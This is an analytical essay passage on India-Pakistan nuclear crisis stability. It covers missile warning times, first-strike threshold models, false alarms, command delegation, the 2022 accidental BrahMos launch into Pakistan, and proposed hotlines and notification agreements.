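A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight. Over a short distance, the coasting time is roughly:

T = √(2R/g)

R is the distance in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula assumes flat ground, no air and a launch angle of 45 degrees. It gives flight times of about 4 minutes for 300 km and 6 minutes for 700 km. The times in the table include about one more minute for powered flight.

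| Weapon | Distance | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr | 70 km | About 2 minutes |
| Ballistic missile | 300 km | About 5 minutes |
| Ballistic missile | 700 km | About 7 minutes |
| BrahMos cruise missile at 3,000 km/h | 300 km | 6 minutes |
| Babur cruise missile at 800 km/h | 300 km | About 22 minutes |

In *Night of Murder*, Jeffrey Lewis gives similar estimates of about seven minutes for a Shaheen missile to reach New Delhi and less than six for India's short-range Pralay to reach Islamabad. A missile on a lower path would arrive sooner. Launched at 25 degrees, it would coast 700 km in about 4 minutes, but it would need enough speed to fly more than 900 km on the normal path.

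A BrahMos can be much harder to detect than a ballistic missile, though it is no faster over these distances. A ground radar might first detect one flying 50 metres up when it was 48 km away, by the calculation used earlier for India's defences. The missile would cover that distance in 58 seconds.

Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos missile heading for Nur Khan air base in May 2025 might have a nuclear warhead, according to NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*. That figure is about right if the missile flew low and operators took 15 to 30 seconds to recognise it, but a radar closer to the border or a radar aircraft could have given more warning. Sanaullah is a politician and did not cite any military records, and The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025)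 reports that he was also crediting President Trump with preventing a disaster.

Even if he was right, Pakistan did not have to decide on nuclear retaliation in those 30 to 45 seconds. One missile aimed at a transport base could not disarm the country, so its leaders could wait to see what kind of explosion it caused. Waiting would be much harder if dozens of missiles were heading for garrisons and command posts.

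Suppose Pakistan detected such an attack from 700 km away. If it took 90 seconds to identify the missiles, two minutes to reach the prime minister and two minutes to send orders to the crews, Pakistan would have only 90 seconds left to decide and fire. Lewis thinks a warning is extremely unlikely to reach either country's prime minister before the missiles land. Leaders who wanted to use their weapons before losing them would therefore have to act before India launched anything, or tell their officers in advance what to do.

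### When would firing first make sense?

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, the American economist Daniel Ellsberg (1960) worked out how likely an enemy attack would have to be before striking first looked better than waiting. He called this probability the "critical risk".

Suppose striking first would cost Pakistan F, being struck first would cost it S, and its leaders think the probability of an Indian attack is x. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, then:

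Expected cost of waiting: x × S

Cost of striking first: F

Striking first pays only if x is greater than F/S

With F = 80 and S = 100, Pakistan's leaders would have to think an attack was more than 80 per cent likely. F is high because India would retaliate. Pakistan has little chance of destroying India's arsenal, which is spread over a much larger country and may include warheads at sea.

Abdul Moiz Khan, a researcher in Islamabad, warns that India's deployed warheads could create a "use-it-or-lose-it" dilemma. But the prospect of losing a weapon is a reason to use it only if using it leads to a better result. Firing all its missiles at Indian cities would not protect Pakistan's own cities. If Pakistan would suffer as much after firing first as it would if India struck first, its leaders would have no reason to fire, even if they were certain that India was about to attack.

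Waiting may also have a cost without a nuclear attack, for example if Pakistan is losing a conventional war. If this cost is N, the threshold becomes:

(F − N) ÷ (S − N)

The numbers in the next table are invented, but they show which beliefs matter most.

| What Pakistani leaders believe | N | F | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India could still retaliate heavily | 0 | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Firing first would destroy much of India's arsenal | 0 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
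| India would attack only weapons and spare the cities | 0 | 80 | 60 | Firing first never pays |
| Pakistan is losing a conventional war | 40 | 80 | 100 | 67% |
| Pakistan is close to conventional defeat | 70 | 80 | 100 | 33% |

An Indian army deep inside Pakistan could therefore create more pressure to use nuclear weapons than a fleet of Indian satellites. The model also covers only an all-out attack. Pakistani leaders might expect to suffer much less from firing a single Nasr at Indian troops, especially if they thought India's threat of massive retaliation was a bluff.

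The vulnerability of Pakistan's launchers affects India's choice more directly. If India could destroy most of them, its losses from striking first might fall to 30, while its losses from being struck first stayed at 100. India's threshold would then be only 30 per cent. Pakistani leaders who understood this would think an Indian attack more likely, so x would rise even though their own threshold had not changed.

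### How fear and false alarms add up

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how two sides' fears can multiply, because each worries about what the other is afraid of. A simple example, which is not Schelling's own model, gives an idea of the effect. Suppose India and Pakistan each start with a 10 per cent estimate that the other will attack. Each then adds half of the other's estimate, because a frightened opponent is more likely to strike. Both end up at 20 per cent:

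10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20

If each adds 80 per cent of the other's estimate, both end up at 50 per cent:

10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50

That exceeds India's 30 per cent threshold in the example above, although neither government started with a strong reason to expect an attack.

False alarms can have a similar effect. Suppose Pakistani leaders think there is a 5 per cent chance of an imminent attack. They then receive a warning of a kind that would appear 90 per cent of the time before a real attack and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. The chance of an attack rises to:

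(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32 per cent

A second, independent warning of the same quality would raise the probability from 32 to 81 per cent, just over Pakistan's threshold of 80. But if both warnings came from the same faulty radar, the probability should stay at 32 per cent. Officers who did not know that the warnings shared a source could count the same error twice and recommend a nuclear attack.

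The United States received several false warnings of Soviet missile attacks in 1979 and 1980 and put some of its nuclear forces on alert. Scientific American's *India’s Inadvertent Missile Launch Underscores the Risk of Accidental Nuclear Warfare* notes that missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, but five to 10 minutes to fly from India to Pakistan's capital or nuclear command posts. Indian and Pakistani officers would have much less time to discover a similar mistake.

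AI surveillance could increase the fear of losing nuclear weapons without finding a single launcher. Analyst Sahar Khan argues that leaders may feel they have to escalate quickly if they think an opponent is monitoring or targeting their command system. A Pakistani general who believed exaggerated claims about India's software might press for early action even if Pakistan's launchers were well hidden.

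Leaders may not calculate calmly. Ellsberg warned that a government could act on impulse, or that subordinates could act without permission. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, similarly identify accidents and leaders' limited control over themselves and others as sources of risk. A high threshold does not remove these dangers, although Ellsberg thought leaders would take more care to prevent accidents and hasty decisions when striking first looked worse.

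### Moving the Nasr forward

The Nasr creates a more immediate dilemma because its range is only 70 km. A launcher would have to be within 90 km of the border to hit Indian troops 20 km inside Pakistan. India's planned radar jets could track moving vehicles throughout that area from Indian airspace, and Indian aircraft could attack targets there with conventional weapons.

| Pakistan's choice | Advantage | Danger |
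|---|---|---|
| Leave launchers in their garrisons | India can see that they are not moving | India knows many of the garrisons and could destroy the launchers there |
| Move launchers without warheads | The launchers are harder to hit, and the warheads stay under central control | India may think the warheads are on board |
| Move launchers with warheads | Crews can fire soon after an order | India could capture or destroy a warhead, or jam the order |
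| Also let local commanders decide | Crews can fire even if communications fail | One officer's mistake could start a nuclear war |

Clary and Narang think the Nasr's garrisons are near the border. If so, its crews might need to leave early in a conflict simply to survive. Indian leaders who saw the crews leave could conclude that Pakistan was preparing to fire, and attack the crews sooner.

The commander of a Nasr missile battery would feel much more pressure to fire early than Pakistan's leaders would. An Indian column advancing at 10 km/h could reach a battery 30 km away in three hours, and the commander might see firing as the only alternative to losing the weapons. But if Pakistan lost all 24 Nasr launchers, it would still have 102 other land-based launchers. Its leaders could accept the loss rather than risk Indian retaliation against the whole country, as long as they still controlled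 the decision to fire.

The political scientists Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver classify Pakistan's command system as "conditional", meaning that central leaders control the weapons in peacetime but rapidly delegate authority in a crisis. According to a summary of their work in South Asian Voices, technical teams at Pakistani bases can bypass the electronic locks on the warheads during a crisis. Pakistani officials, however, have long stressed central control, and outsiders cannot check how much authority an officer would receive.

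In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019), Feroz Hassan Khan, a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School, suggests that one reason for flexibility is that Pakistan's command system has to cope with a "sudden transition from peace to crises to war management". An attack on the leaders would be an even stronger reason. Lewis thinks India would be more likely to try to kill Pakistan's political leaders before they could order the launchers to disperse than to attack the launchers directly.

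Delegation would help Pakistan retaliate after such an attack, but the risk grows with the number of officers who can fire. If six battery commanders each had a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one launch would be:

1 − 0.99⁶ = 6 per cent

Pakistan could reduce this risk by giving authority to a few senior deputies in different places instead of the battery commanders. The deputies would still need working communications, so India could weaken this safeguard by jamming Pakistan's radios, even if India only wanted to disrupt a conventional defence.

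### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

Pakistani officers might not know whether an incoming missile, such as India's BrahMos, was nuclear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reports that US intelligence lists the BrahMos as conventional and that there is no public evidence it can carry a nuclear warhead. *Crisis by Confusion*, from the Islamabad centre CISS, replies that the missile's payload of 200 to 300 kg is enough for a compact nuclear warhead and that some of the aircraft that carry the missile are under India's nuclear command.

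The Pakistani case shows that India might be able to build a nuclear-armed BrahMos, but not that it has built one. However, a Pakistani officer with less than a minute to assess an incoming BrahMos would have to rely on what Pakistan believes about the missile, even if that belief is wrong.

CISS also points to a conventional "bunker-buster" version of India's Agni-V. If India deployed it, Pakistan could no longer assume that every Agni-V was nuclear, which might discourage a hasty response. But India could also use the conventional version against the tunnels that protect Pakistan's nuclear launchers.

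The target can be as ambiguous as the missile, because Pakistan's launchers are dual-capable. Suppose India set out to destroy conventional missiles but also destroyed a quarter of Pakistan's remaining longer-range launchers each day:

| Days of fighting | Longer-range launchers left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48 |
| 1 | 36 |
| 2 | 27 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 15 |

If the fighting lasted four days, as it did in May 2025, Pakistan would lose more than two-thirds of these launchers even without India attempting a disarming strike. Its leaders might decide to threaten nuclear use while they still had a large force. But unlike a sudden attack, slow losses would also give them time to hide the remaining launchers, warn India and ask other countries to intervene.

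Abdul Moiz Khan warns that India could face a similar problem at sea. If Pakistani ships hunted an Indian submarine carrying nuclear warheads because they thought it was conventionally armed, India might fear losing those warheads.

### The accidental launch of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile without a warhead, almost certainly a BrahMos, into Pakistan. The times below are in Pakistan time and come mainly from the Federation of American Scientists.

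| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 6:43:43 pm | Pakistani radar detects the missile 104 km inside India |
| 6:46:45 pm | The missile crosses the border |
| 6:50:29 pm | It crashes near the town of Mian Channu, damaging civilian property but injuring nobody |
| 10 March | Pakistan's military describes the flight to journalists |
| 11 March | India publicly admits the launch |
| 14 March, 1 pm | Pakistani bases reportedly come off high alert |

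There are reasons to doubt Pakistan's claim that it tracked the missile perfectly. India said the launch was near Ambala, about 175 km from where Pakistan first detected the missile. The federation thinks India's account is more likely because there is a known BrahMos base near Ambala. If the missile was launched there and flew at 3,000 km/h, Pakistan would have missed the first three and a half minutes of its flight.

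The reported speeds are also hard to reconcile. Dawn's *Indian missile flew over 100km inside Pakistan* (2022) quotes the air force as saying that the missile flew at up to three times the speed of sound and covered 124 km inside Pakistan in three minutes and 44 seconds. That averages about 2,000 km/h, less than twice the speed of sound at the reported height of 40,000 feet. The missile may have slowed before it crashed, or some of the published figures may be wrong.

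India changed its explanation for accidentally firing a missile into Pakistan. The defence ministry first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (2022). Officials later blamed human error. The Indian Air Force told a court that a crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged into a junction box and had failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). Abhinav Sharma, one of three officers the air force dismissed, said he had no specific duty to plug in or unplug the connectors.

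The communication afterwards was even more worrying. Pakistani officials said India did not use the military hotline. Christopher Clary points out in *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, published by War on the Rocks, that a 1991 agreement requires each country to investigate accidental airspace violations promptly and tell the other's air force the results "without delay". India may not have known at first where the missile had landed, but this does not explain two days of silence.

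Pakistan reportedly stopped all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and put strike aircraft on high alert. USIP cites reports that the country prepared a retaliatory strike but held back. Pakistan had some reasons to suspect an accident. Frank O'Donnell, a specialist on South Asian security, says in South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O’Donnell* that there were no Indian troop movements or intercepted messages to suggest an attack.

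These clues would have been missing in February 2019, when India had reportedly threatened to fire missiles unless Pakistan returned a captured pilot. Pakistan could easily have mistaken a stray BrahMos for the first of those missiles. The Indian government's lawyer told the Delhi High Court that the accident "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

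### Hotlines, notices and other remedies

A hotline call could not have helped much during the missile's flight, which Pakistan tracked for less than seven minutes, but it could have shortened the alert that followed. India and Pakistan already have hotlines, and Clary notes that they have discussed a separate one for nuclear matters for almost two decades. A nuclear hotline would be more suitable than a link between army officers, but it would help only if the two countries used it.

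The two countries also notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, under a 2005 agreement that does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos and Babur. Clary supports adding them, but accepts that this would probably not have prevented the 2022 accident, because India did not plan that launch. Notification would still be useful during a tense period, when one side might otherwise mistake a test for an attack.

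A 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents has a similar gap, since it may not cover a missile with no nuclear warhead. *Accidental/Inadvertent Indian Missile Launch and Procedural Arms Control in South Asia*, a paper from a University of Maryland research centre, proposes five measures, including notification of incidents and a ban on tests in areas where forces are deployed. A rule requiring notice of any stray missile within, say, 15 minutes would be clearer than "without delay". Pakistan's 2022 demand for a joint inquiry, set out in its Press Information Department's *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022), was less realistic because India would have had to reveal how its missile units work.

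Extending the 1988 agreement against attacking nuclear installations to missile garrisons and air bases would be difficult. Reactors are large and hard to hide, so the countries lose little by exchanging lists of them. But a list of Pakistan's warhead stores would give India the information it would need for a disarming strike. A promise not to attack publicly known command headquarters would be safer, and it might have reduced the alarm over Nur Khan.

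*Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, a 2026 essay, proposes automatic signals that would tell an opponent a missile is conventional. But a country launching a nuclear attack could send the same signal, and the essay predicts that both sides would use deception in wartime. The signal would be most useful after an accident, together with a phone call and evidence that no other missiles were being prepared.

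Sahar Khan proposes a hotline for drone incidents and an informal understanding not to carry out cyberattacks near nuclear command systems. Neither country could easily verify that the other was honoring the understanding, because software planted for spying can look much like software planted for sabotage. But it could still discourage risky operations, since each country would suffer if the other lost control of its nuclear weapons. The hotline would be easier to set up and could help if software misidentified a drone or someone sent false signals.

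Some measures do not need an agreement. Clary suggests that crews set missiles by default to fly to empty land, such as parts of the Thar Desert, and avoid practising with the coordinates of real targets. Indian sources told journalists that the 2022 missile followed its planned wartime route but that "certain factors" kept any target out of danger. If that is true, India already had a partial safeguard, but the missile still came down beside a Pakistani town.
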